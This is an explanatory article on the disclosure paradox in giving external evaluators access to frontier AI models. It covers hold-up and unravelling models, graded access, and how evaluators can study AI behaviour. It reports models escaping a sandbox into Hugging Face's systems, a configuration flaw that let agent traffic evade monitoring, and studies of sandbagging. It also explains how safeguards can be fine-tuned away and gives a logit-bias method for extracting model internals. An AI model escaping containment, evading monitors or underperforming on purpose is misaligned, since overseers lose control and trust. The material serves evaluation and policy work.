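# The disclosure paradox in giving external evaluators access to frontier AI models

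## What the disclosure paradox is, and where it appears in AI evaluation

The disclosure paradox, also called Arrow's information paradox after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is a problem in trading information. A buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer no longer needs to pay. A similar problem arises when a company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) lets outsiders check how safe those models are. The outsiders cannot tell which of the company's secrets bear on safety until they have seen them, and the company cannot take back what they have seen.

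The disclosure paradox arose in an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI models had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out how the models had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had to ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were examining. They then requested a fuller set of transcripts, the records of what the models did, to make up for limitations in the first set. They probably could not have framed the second request without seeing the first set.

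METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had worked in much the same way a year earlier with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage, and METR obtained further non-public evidence by following up on claims in the drafts.

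### Arrow's argument

Arrow stated the paradox in 1962. He wrote that when information is for sale, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he knows the information", and that by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost" (quoted in Leppälä, 2013, *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*).

Suppose an inventor has found a cheaper way to make steel. A steelmaker who hears the price will want to know what the method is. If the inventor explains it, the steelmaker can use it without paying, but if the inventor refuses, the steelmaker has to bid without knowing what is for sale. Patents are the usual remedy. They remove the inventor's reason for keeping quiet, although, as Leppälä points out, they do not make the method any easier to value in advance.

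Buyers are often unsure about the quality of ordinary goods too. Arrow (1973), in *Information and Economic Behavior*, observed that a buyer can properly judge a car, if at all, only after considerable experience of it. But a test driver can return the car, and a firm that buys a disappointing machine can resell it, though at a loss. Information can't be given up in either way, because whoever passes it on still has it. The recipient can also pass it on again for far less than it cost to discover. Arrow also remarked that uncertainty about quality often does serious economic harm only where a choice is hard to undo. Disclosure is an extreme case by that measure, because recipients can't forget information on request.

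Leppälä thinks economists have overstated the paradox, because people can usually describe what a piece of information is about without giving it away. The strictest form of the paradox applies only to something like a string of binary digits that nobody can describe except by reading it out. If it applied to all information, nobody could ask a question without already knowing the answer. When a description is possible, the buyer's doubts are instead about whether the seller has the information and will hand it over honestly.

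This helps an evaluator up to a point. It can ask for every cyberattack test since June without having seen one, but it can't ask for something it doesn't know exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same problem for regulators: they can't use a legal power to request materials unless they know whom to ask, and outsiders may not know that a system exists if its developer uses it only internally. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), expertise also affects whether a party in a lawsuit over AI can frame a targeted request at all.

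In March 2026, METR found a flaw inside Anthropic that shows the kind of thing a general request would miss. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, caused Anthropic's software to misclassify its internal AI agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a list of document titles would probably not have led anyone to it.

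Sometimes describing a secret is enough to reveal it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed parts of the evidence before publication, and METR wrote that some of the removals were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. Leppälä treats such cases as exceptions, giving business ideas and screenplays as examples. They may be less exceptional in frontier AI, where just knowing that a technique works can help a competitor.

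### The parties and their secrets

The developer starts with nearly all the information. External evaluators, such as METR, are people or organizations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar work, and governments also act as regulators and receive warnings. The public bears the risk but sees the least information. Most of the precautions exist because of rival developers and attackers, who take no part in the process.

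Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe what each side may want to keep from the other. The table draws largely on their account and adds internal test results and dangerous-capability findings, which show whether a model can help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Secret | Holder | Reason for guarding it |
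|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Developer | Whoever copies them can run the model without having paid to train it |
| Architecture and training methods | Developer | Rivals could reach the same performance with less computing power |
| Training data | Developer | It is costly to assemble and may contain personal or copyrighted material |
| Internal test results and incident reports | Developer | They can expose weaknesses to attackers and lapses to everyone |
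| Details of safeguards | Developer | Attackers could use them to get round the safeguards |
| Test questions and scoring methods | Evaluator | A developer could train a model to do well on them |
| Dangerous-capability findings | Developer, evaluator or both | The details could guide someone who wants to cause harm |

These secrets can leak in different ways. Weights are a very large file, and an evaluator can run or inspect a model without taking the file away. But a person can take a training method away just by remembering it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that technical improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a single good idea can be worth a lot to a competitor.

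### Three transfers

Information moves between these parties in three main ways, and the risks fall differently in each.

The first transfer is from developer to evaluator, and here the developer has the most to lose. An evaluator with deep access may learn how to defeat a model's safeguards, and one that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Attackers may also target the evaluator instead of the developer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for running public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. To protect confidential information, its staff use codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, even when both speakers know which model they mean (METR, 2026).

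In this transfer, the evaluator risks putting its name to a conclusion drawn from evidence the developer picked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe a review limited to what the developer chooses to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access still depends on the developer's discretion, and outsiders seldom see source code, training data or internal test results.

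The second transfer, from evaluator to developer, often happens as a side effect of testing. An evaluator usually sends its questions to a model running on the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. If the questions later enter the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. The evaluator could lose a test that may have been hard to build, and others could lose scores they rely on. Yet the developer has a fair reason to monitor the testing, since it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side requires something that the other wants to keep private.

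The paradox returns in a third transfer, when evaluators report their findings to the public or a government, which is now in the buyer's position. In its November 2026 assessment, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must decide how far to trust the conclusions without seeing that evidence, because Anthropic could not show it to them without also showing it to its rivals.

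METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By giving an evaluator access, the developer risks leaks and bad publicity. The evaluator risks its reputation if readers think a heavily redacted report is hiding problems, and perhaps its future access if it publishes too much. Publishing a dangerous-capability finding also creates risks for third parties, because the details that would convince a sceptic may also help an attacker.

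### Where the comparison with a sale is loose

Arrow's seller fears that the buyer will hear the information and then not pay for it, but an evaluator usually pays nothing anyway. METR states that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have provided it with access and with tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. A developer can even pay for the evaluation itself. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see.

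In return, the developer gets credibility or permission. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) names more rigorous testing and greater trust from governments, regulators and the public as the main benefits of wider access. Permission matters more as laws begin to require outside checks. An Illinois law, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

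This gives a developer more bargaining power than a seller has. A seller who refuses to show the goods may lose the sale, but a developer can, as Bucknall and colleagues put it, simply walk away from a voluntary evaluation. They add that a badly drafted legal requirement could instead shift power to the evaluator and compromise the security of models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

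Another difference puts the evaluator in a worse position than the buyer. A seller wants the buyer to think the information is valuable, whereas a developer with an awkward, undisclosed test result may want it to seem irrelevant. The evaluator cannot judge the value of documents it has not seen, and the only party that can has a motive to play them down.

### Which motives justify secrecy

Because the developer has no price to protect, its loss has to come from leaks to attackers or rivals, or from embarrassment and its legal consequences. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of leak as its reasons for not publishing everything, since some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

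The argument for secrecy is strongest when it concerns attackers, because the public shares the developer's interest in stopping them, and publishing a guide to a model's safeguards would do little to make the public safer. The argument about rivals is weaker but still reasonable. It supports limiting where information goes after the evaluator has seen it more than it supports withholding it from the evaluator. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could in some respects be a smaller risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move immediately.

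Avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy. In an example from the same paper, an evaluator might discover that a monitoring system failed to detect unauthorised activity by AI agents after the developer had publicly vouched for it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues hold that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since assessments are meant to find such failures. Bucknall and colleagues describe less innocent reasons for secrecy. A developer may keep training data closed to protect itself from copyright claims, or obscure which version of a model an evaluator tested so that it can sell a different one.

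Developers' worry about legal exposure deserves more sympathy than their worry about embarrassment. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer that invites evaluators in may create similar records, while a competitor that refuses outside evaluation creates none. This is unfair as long as evaluation is voluntary, but it is a better argument for holding every developer to the same rules than for letting each one hide its failures.

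In practice, the motives are mixed in the same document. Anthropic described its redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason for anyone who fears a race between developers. An incident report may describe a training technique and a broken promise on the same page, and only someone who has read the unredacted page can tell which one a redaction hides.

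## Why disclosure breaks down: the economic argument

Even a developer with nothing embarrassing to hide can do best by keeping its secrets. The reason is what economists call the hold-up problem, in which one side has to give something up first and the other can then refuse to pay for it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of the problem in which an inventor needs money from an investor. The paper opens with the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose chronometer let sailors find their longitude at sea. Once Harrison had shown officials the device, they had little reason to pay him the reward, and he waited forty years for it.

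### The hold-up model

A seller holds an idea worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The seller could develop the idea alone but would get only a fraction of its value, α₀ω. An investor could help realise the full value but won't invest without knowing something about the idea. So the seller considers disclosing part of it, d, in the hope of getting a price P.

An investor who pays ends up with d − P, and the seller gets P plus α₀(ω − d), the value of the undisclosed remainder to someone working alone. An investor who takes the disclosed part without paying keeps all of d, and the seller has only α₀(ω − d). Not paying always leaves the investor better off by P. The seller anticipates this and discloses nothing.

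If ω = 1 and α₀ = 0.4, a seller who stays silent gets 0.4. A seller who discloses half the idea loses that half to the investor and has 0.2 left, and one who discloses everything has nothing. The seller therefore does best by staying silent, but that wastes 0.6 of value that the two could have shared. If they could enforce a price, anything between 0.4 and 1 for the whole idea would make both better off, and splitting the gain evenly would mean a price of 0.7.

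The usual remedy is a non-disclosure agreement. Stephenson and colleagues think such agreements often fail because they help only after the damage is done. The injured party has to notice the misuse, gather evidence and prove harm in court, and in principle would have to monitor every use of the idea. They propose having software agents negotiate inside a secure enclave, which is meant to prevent the misuse. They also cite a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which concluded that many relationships never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation.

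The model assumes harsher conditions than most real dealings. The investor meets the seller only once and has no reputation to protect, and Stephenson and colleagues leave repeated dealings to later work. An evaluator that misused one developer's secrets would probably never see another's, so outright theft by an established evaluator is unlikely. A developer can still have good reason to refuse access.

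### The developer's calculation

A developer worries that its secrets will leak, not that the evaluator won't pay for them. Suppose the developer gains G from a credible report and would lose V if a particular secret leaked. Suppose also that, by its own estimate, showing the evaluator that secret raises the probability of a leak by p. The developer does better by granting access if G is greater than p × V.

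In this illustrative example, the report is worth $50 million to the developer, which can choose between an ordinary evaluator with a 2% chance of a leak and an exceptionally careful one with a 0.5% chance.

| Loss if the secret leaks | Expected loss, ordinary evaluator | Expected loss, careful evaluator | Highest chance of a leak worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $5 million | 5% |
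| $5 billion | $100 million | $25 million | 1% |
| $20 billion | $400 million | $100 million | 0.25% |

The developer can give either evaluator access if the secret is worth $1 billion, but only the careful one if it is worth $5 billion. If the secret is worth $20 billion, the developer refuses both. That refusal is no criticism of the careful evaluator, since nothing about its conduct could have changed the decision.

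Halving p, the chance of a leak, helps as much as halving V, the value of the secret. But secrets can differ in value by a factor of a thousand, while an evaluator's good character can reduce p only so far. An honest evaluator can still lose a laptop or suffer a theft, as METR did when attackers stole one of its keys. More valuable secrets also attract more determined thieves, so p tends to rise with V. Similarly, Anton and Yao (2004) explore why firms are likely to rely more on secrecy for more significant inventions.

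A developer could easily misuse this calculation by using the wrong numbers. The gain G should be what this particular secret adds to the report, which may be small if the evaluator can reach the same conclusion without it. The probability p should cover only the risk that the evaluator adds. If several hundred employees already know a training method, telling a few more people may add little risk.

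The developer's calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone else. The public could lose far more than V if stolen weights let criminals run a dangerous model, and could gain far more than G if the evaluator's report stopped a dangerous release. So a developer that correctly weighs its own gains and losses can still be too open or too secretive from the public's point of view.

### Should silence count as bad news?

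The calculation treated G, the developer's gain from a report, as fixed, but G depends on what people would have concluded without the report. If they would have assumed the worst, even a mediocre report helps the developer.

One economic argument holds that developers will disclose voluntarily, without being required to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it in 1981, and Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, describes it as the basis for nearly all later research on the subject. Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and can prove its score at no cost. If they all stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 0.5. A developer with a score of 0.8 therefore publishes to correct that estimate, as does everyone else above 0.5. Outsiders now know that the silent developers score between 0 and 0.5, so they assume 0.25,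 and everyone above 0.25 publishes. The next estimate is 0.125. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the developer with the worst score is silent.

If unravelling worked in AI, developers would publish their test results without a law requiring it. The careful ones would publish to set themselves apart, and outsiders could safely think badly of the rest. But the argument assumes that disclosure is free, that developers can't lie about what they disclose, and that outsiders know there is a result to disclose. In AI evaluation, the first two conditions conflict. Outsiders can't rely on a safety claim until someone independent has checked it, and checking it may mean showing secrets to an evaluator. Disclosure then carries the leak risk calculated earlier, so it is no longer free.

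### What a disclosure cost changes

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling. The result is easy to derive when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Let c be the cost of disclosure, on the same scale as the scores. A developer with score x ends up with x − c if it publishes. If it stays silent it gets s, the average score of all the silent developers, because that is what outsiders will assume about it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, express the choice as a single condition: disclose only if x is at least c + s. There is therefore a cut-off score, t, at which a developer is indifferent:

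t = c + s

The silent developers are those between 0 and t, and since scores are evenly spread, their average is half of t:

s = t/2

Putting the second equation into the first gives t = c + t/2, so t = 2c and s = c. Developers with scores below 2c stay silent, and outsiders correctly assume that their average score is c.

If c is 0.1, for example, every developer that scores below 0.2 stays silent, and outsiders rate them all at 0.1. A developer that scores 0.15 is underrated, but proving its score would leave it with only 0.05 after subtracting c, so it stays silent. Half of the silent developers are underrated in this way. When c reaches 0.5, the cut-off reaches 1 and nobody publishes.

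Suppose the difference between the worst and best possible safety reputations is worth $500 million to a developer, and outsiders know roughly how valuable each developer's secrets are. On the earlier figures for the ordinary evaluator, the expected loss on a $1 billion secret is $20 million, so c is 0.04 and only developers that score below 0.08 stay silent. For a $5 billion secret, c is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.4. For a $20 billion secret, c is 0.8 and even a developer with a perfect score stays silent. A developer that scores 0.9 might therefore stay silent while one that scores 0.3 publishes, because the safer developer's secrets are worth more.

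Before drawing conclusions from a missing result, readers should consider how much publishing it would have harmed the developer. A pass rate on a well-known test gives away very little, so readers have good grounds for suspicion if a developer leaves it out. A missing account of a training method supports almost no conclusion about safety, because the developer may be protecting a trade secret. Developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate the harm of publishing, and an evaluator who has seen the withheld information can check their claims in a way that readers can't. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving developers a limited time to request redactions while the evaluator keeps editorial control of the report, which would let the evaluator refuse redactions meant only to save face.

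A redaction also shows that a result exists, but if a report doesn't mention a test, the developer may never have run it. Verrecchia describes models, beginning with one by Ronald Dye in 1985, in which doubt about whether a firm has anything to disclose is enough to keep some firms silent even when disclosure costs nothing.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 75% chance that a developer ran a certain test. Developers that ran it and scored below one third will withhold their scores. They make up half of the silent group, and their average score is one sixth. The other half never ran the test and would be expected to average one half. The group as a whole therefore averages one third, so a developer that scored just under a third gains nothing by disclosing. If outsiders were 96% sure that the test took place, the cut-off would fall to one sixth. Requiring developers to list the tests they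 ran, even without the results, would therefore make it harder to hide a low score by staying silent. Without such a rule, a developer may be better off not testing, and Verrecchia notes that firms sometimes do best by committing never to learn the information.

Even when disclosure is costly, every firm may still disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues show that this can happen if very bad outcomes are common enough, because outsiders would think so badly of a silent firm that even a poor performer would pay to correct them. If scores run from 0 to 1, there is a limit to how badly outsiders can think of a silent firm. AI safety may be closer to the case without that limit, since the worst developer might cause a catastrophe and not merely score zero. But this would push developers to disclose only if customers and investors treated unexplained silence as a sign of possible catastrophe, and it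 is far from obvious that they do.

The cost of disclosure also differs between firms in ways outsiders can't observe. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that many of the forecasts contained bad news, which couldn't happen if every firm faced the same fixed cost. So firms volunteer bad results when disclosure costs them little enough, and some firms with good results keep quiet because disclosure would cost them too much.

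In AI, disclosure may hurt the most advanced developers most. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. The warning contains no technical details. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that hears the warning may suspect that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. This speedup hurts a lab with a big lead more than a lab without one.

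To illustrate Ding's formulas, suppose that 60% of labs with a danger to report are advanced, and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab issuing the warning is advanced. A warning is worth 2 to any lab, minus the cost of preparing the report, which varies. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a less advanced lab loses 1. The rival then speeds up after half of all warnings, and less advanced labs are one and a half times as likely to warn as advanced ones. Advanced labs are less likely to warn defenders even when the danger is equally serious, because they lose more if a rival speeds up.

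### Asking about a secret without seeing it

Leppälä's reply to Arrow, that people can usually describe information without giving it away, leads him to a formula for what a buyer should be willing to pay:

price = relevance × capability × reliability

Relevance is what the true answer would be worth to the buyer. Capability is the chance that the seller knows it, and reliability is the chance that the seller will pass it on honestly. If an answer would be worth 100 to the buyer, and the seller has an 80% chance of knowing it and a 50% chance of telling the truth, the buyer should pay up to 40 before seeing the answer.

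The concept of relevance applies fairly well to evaluators, because an evaluator that asks for the results of a sabotage test has a good idea why they matter. It can also form a view of capability, meaning here whether the developer ran the test competently. Leppälä suggests that buyers can judge capability from visible investment, credentials and reputation. Similarly, an evaluator could look at how many people a developer employs on testing and how well its past results have held up.

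Leppälä's own model shows that the reply has a problem with reliability. In the model, a research firm that doesn't compete with its customers loses nothing by telling the truth, so Leppälä assumes it is truthful. But a manufacturer that resells the same information to a direct rival would lose its advantage by telling the truth, so its reliability is zero and no rival will buy from it. A developer answering questions about its own safety failures is more like the manufacturer. It loses nothing by being candid about documents that wouldn't harm it, but the evaluator needs those documents least.

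False information can also be worse than none. Leppälä points out that buyers should allow for the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Suppose a true answer is worth 100 to an evaluator, acting on a false one would lose it 300, and the developer's answer has a 72% chance of being true. The expected value of the answer is then 72 minus 84, or −12. An evaluator that intends to rely on such an answer to clear a model for release would do better not to ask.

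An evaluator, though, is in one respect better placed than Leppälä's buyer, who can check the information only after paying and could never prove in court that the seller lied. The evaluator can compare the developer's answer with logs, interview staff and rerun the test. These checks require access, so Leppälä's reply doesn't remove the need for disclosure, but it does let the two sides agree on what the evaluation should cover before the developer has shown anything.

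### Partial disclosure and the threat of a rival

Anton and Yao study how a seller can profit from an idea that no law protects. In *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994), they found that even an inventor with little money can expect a sizeable share of an invention's value. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005) explains that the inventor gets this share by revealing everything to one company for free and then threatening to tell its competitor.

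Suppose the invention is worth 100 to a company that has it alone, but only 30 to each of two companies that share it. Once the first company knows the secret, it could refuse to pay. But the inventor could then threaten to sell the secret to the second company, and the threat is believable because the second company would pay up to about 30. The first company does better by paying the inventor about 30 to keep quiet, which leaves it with about 70 instead of 30.

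A developer probably could not use this threat. An evaluator loses nothing if a second evaluator learns the same secret, and a developer that passed its training methods to a competitor would mainly hurt itself. Unlike Anton and Yao's inventor, who has no factory, the developer already uses its secrets in its own products. If anything, the evaluator could threaten the developer, because once it knows the secret it could tell a rival. Confidentiality terms in evaluation contracts exist partly to remove that threat.

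Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, offer a more promising approach: the seller discloses part of the idea and stakes money on its claims about the rest. For example, two companies are trying to develop a product that is worth 100 if only one of them succeeds and nothing if both do, because competition eliminates the profit. Each has a 20% chance of success. The seller has know-how that would raise a company's chance to 60%, and it can stake 10 of its own money.

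With these illustrative numbers in Anton and Yao's equations, the seller gives both companies enough free know-how for a 40% chance of success. The companies infer from the amount disclosed that the seller can raise that chance to 60%, and they compete for the rest of the know-how. The winner agrees to pay the seller about 73 if it is the only company to succeed, and the seller agrees to pay the winner 10 otherwise. On average, the seller earns 20. A seller with only enough know-how for a 40% chance could bluff by disclosing the same amount, but it would average only 10 under this contract, the same as it could have earned by being honest about how much it knew.

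The seller needs money of its own to risk. If it can risk only 5, it has to give away enough to bring both companies to 50%, and it earns 10. If it has nothing to risk, it gives everything away and earns nothing.

A developer could copy parts of this arrangement by showing an evaluator some of its records and agreeing to pay a large penalty if the rest turned out to contradict its account. But Anton and Yao's contract depends on everyone being able to observe whether the product made a profit. Safety has no equivalent outcome to observe, because a model with poor safeguards may go years without causing harm. No realistic penalty would cover a catastrophe, either. The developer's contract would have to depend on something an outsider could verify later, such as an undisclosed incident coming to light.

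A sample chosen by the developer is also weaker evidence about safety than about know-how. In the 2002 model, more know-how is always better, and nobody can give away know-how they don't have, so giving away a lot is good evidence of having a lot. But an evaluator who sees ninety clean transcripts learns nothing about the other ten if the developer chose which ninety to show. Stephenson and colleagues describe a buyer who verifies that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little gasoline. The buyer may expect a forklift and get an elephant. Those were sensible questions, but only someone who knew the product was an elephant would have thought to ask how much water it drinks. Partial disclosure is therefore much more convincing when the evaluator picks the sample.

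Two further ideas in Anton and Yao's 2005 review suit evaluators better, because they concern people who judge ideas rather than buy them. The review describes a model by Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti in which an inventor will go ahead only if two experts both approve of the idea. Either expert could steal it, but would still need the other's opinion, and asking for that opinion would reveal that the idea was worth stealing. A developer could try something similar by dividing an evaluation among several evaluators so that none of them learned enough to be useful to a competitor. But then none of them would see the whole system, and some flaws appear only when one person can put the pieces together.

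Anton and Yao also observe that an intermediary such as a venture capitalist can judge what an idea is worth but has less reason than a direct buyer to take it. An independent evaluator is in much the same position, as long as it doesn't train frontier models or advise the companies that do. It has little use for a training method except to judge whether the model is safe. That removes most of the temptation to take the method, but a thief could still steal it from the evaluator, or an employee could later take it to a rival, so a developer with a $20 billion secret might still refuse to share it.

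## Graded access: what each level reveals and what it lets evaluators find

A developer can give an evaluator limited access to a model through an interface the developer controls, and widen that access if the first tests give a reason to. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) sets out this approach, describing "controlled, arm's length interactions" between outsiders and an AI system. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it.

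Shevlane's main aim was to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what the same approach could do for outside researchers. They proposed a research API, which would offer more access than the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Each researcher would get "minimal sufficient access", meaning the least that the work requires. Seven of the 12 AI researchers they interviewed, all of them in academia, said access could decide whether they pursued a project at all.

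Nobody can be sure how much access is enough without knowing what deeper access would have revealed, which is the disclosure paradox. Granting access in steps helps, because a suspicious result at one level can justify a request for the next. It doesn't help when a fault leaves no trace at the first level, because the evaluator then has no particular reason to ask for more.

### From outputs to weights

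A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a stack of layers, and the values at each layer are called activations. The final layer's activations are a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Deeper access exposes earlier stages of this process.

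With black-box access, evaluators see only what the model writes. They can measure its abilities and search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. In their paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access the model's written reasoning and a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the helpful-only version can show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is just refusing. A rival could learn a lot from outputs, for instance by training its own model to imitate them, but any customer can do that once the model is on sale. The extra risk comes mainly from the helpful-only version, which a malicious evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack.

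Token probabilities make measurements more precise. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" to a request for help with an attack. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer, whereas token probabilities would show how likely it is after one question. Token probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design to a rival, as OpenAI and Google learned in 2024.

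Activations let evaluators study how a model reached its answer. Evaluators often use a probe, a small program trained to detect specific information in the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Testers could try thousands of conversations and still miss the ones where it happens. If no probe could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers. Evaluators who can also alter the activations can push a model towards a suspected failure without finding a prompt that triggers it.

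The numbers that evaluators receive can also help someone rebuild the model. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, but that sharing certain products of weights and activations might let the recipient work out the weights. A ban on sharing any weights could therefore block safe disclosures and still fail to protect the weights.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. Safety training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid a model's safeguards almost entirely. Fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. Reading transcripts and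 varying the prompts didn't work. Training one model on a single worked example raised its scores enough to expose it as a sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of five models correctly. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model ends up with a tested method for removing its safeguards, which would be more useful to an attacker than to a rival developer.

White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish it from "de facto" white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the weights but can't copy them. Their lists of the testing techniques each form allows differ only in copying the weights, which isn't a test. A developer could therefore keep the weights on its own servers without making the evaluation less rigorous, provided its interface allowed any analysis. Casper and colleagues regard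 designing such an interface as an open research problem.

Evaluators can use outside-the-box material, such as training data, source code and internal test results, to decide where to look. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. Its own data scientists didn't find until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked about the weighting at the start. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who, without such material, published an explanation of a model's behaviour based on how they believed its developer had trained it, then learned that the developer had probably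 used a different method.

Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. An evaluator who learns the procedure can also remember it, so the levels of access can't be ranked on a single scale from safe to risky. A developer might reasonably let an evaluator fine-tune a model before explaining how it trained the model.

### What token probabilities gave away

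OpenAI and Google used to offer token probabilities to ordinary customers while keeping their models' designs secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could use the probabilities to work out a model's width.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens produces five scores for each prompt. It computes all five from the same two numbers, so every list of scores is a mixture of two fixed lists. Once an outsider has collected lists from two different prompts, every later list is a combination of those two, and the outsider can conclude that the width is 2. Real models have widths in the thousands and vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the method is the same. The outsider collects lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model, that happened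 at 2,048, its true width.

Commercial interfaces didn't show the full list of scores. OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus to four unlikely tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside a reference token. They then subtracted the bonus to get each token's original score relative to the reference. For example, if a token with a bonus of 20 came out 3 points above the reference, its original score was 17 points below. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave the full list.

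With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models. Finding the width of a small model called ada (1,024) cost about $1, babbage (2,048) cost $2, and two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the entire final matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20. OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness at about the same time and published their own estimate of that width, about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

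OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues proposed defences that included removing logit bias, refusing requests that combined it with probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. The leak was hard to close completely. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI still offered logit bias along with the probability of the likeliest token. A customer could find the smallest bias that made another token the likeliest, and calculate that token's probability from it.

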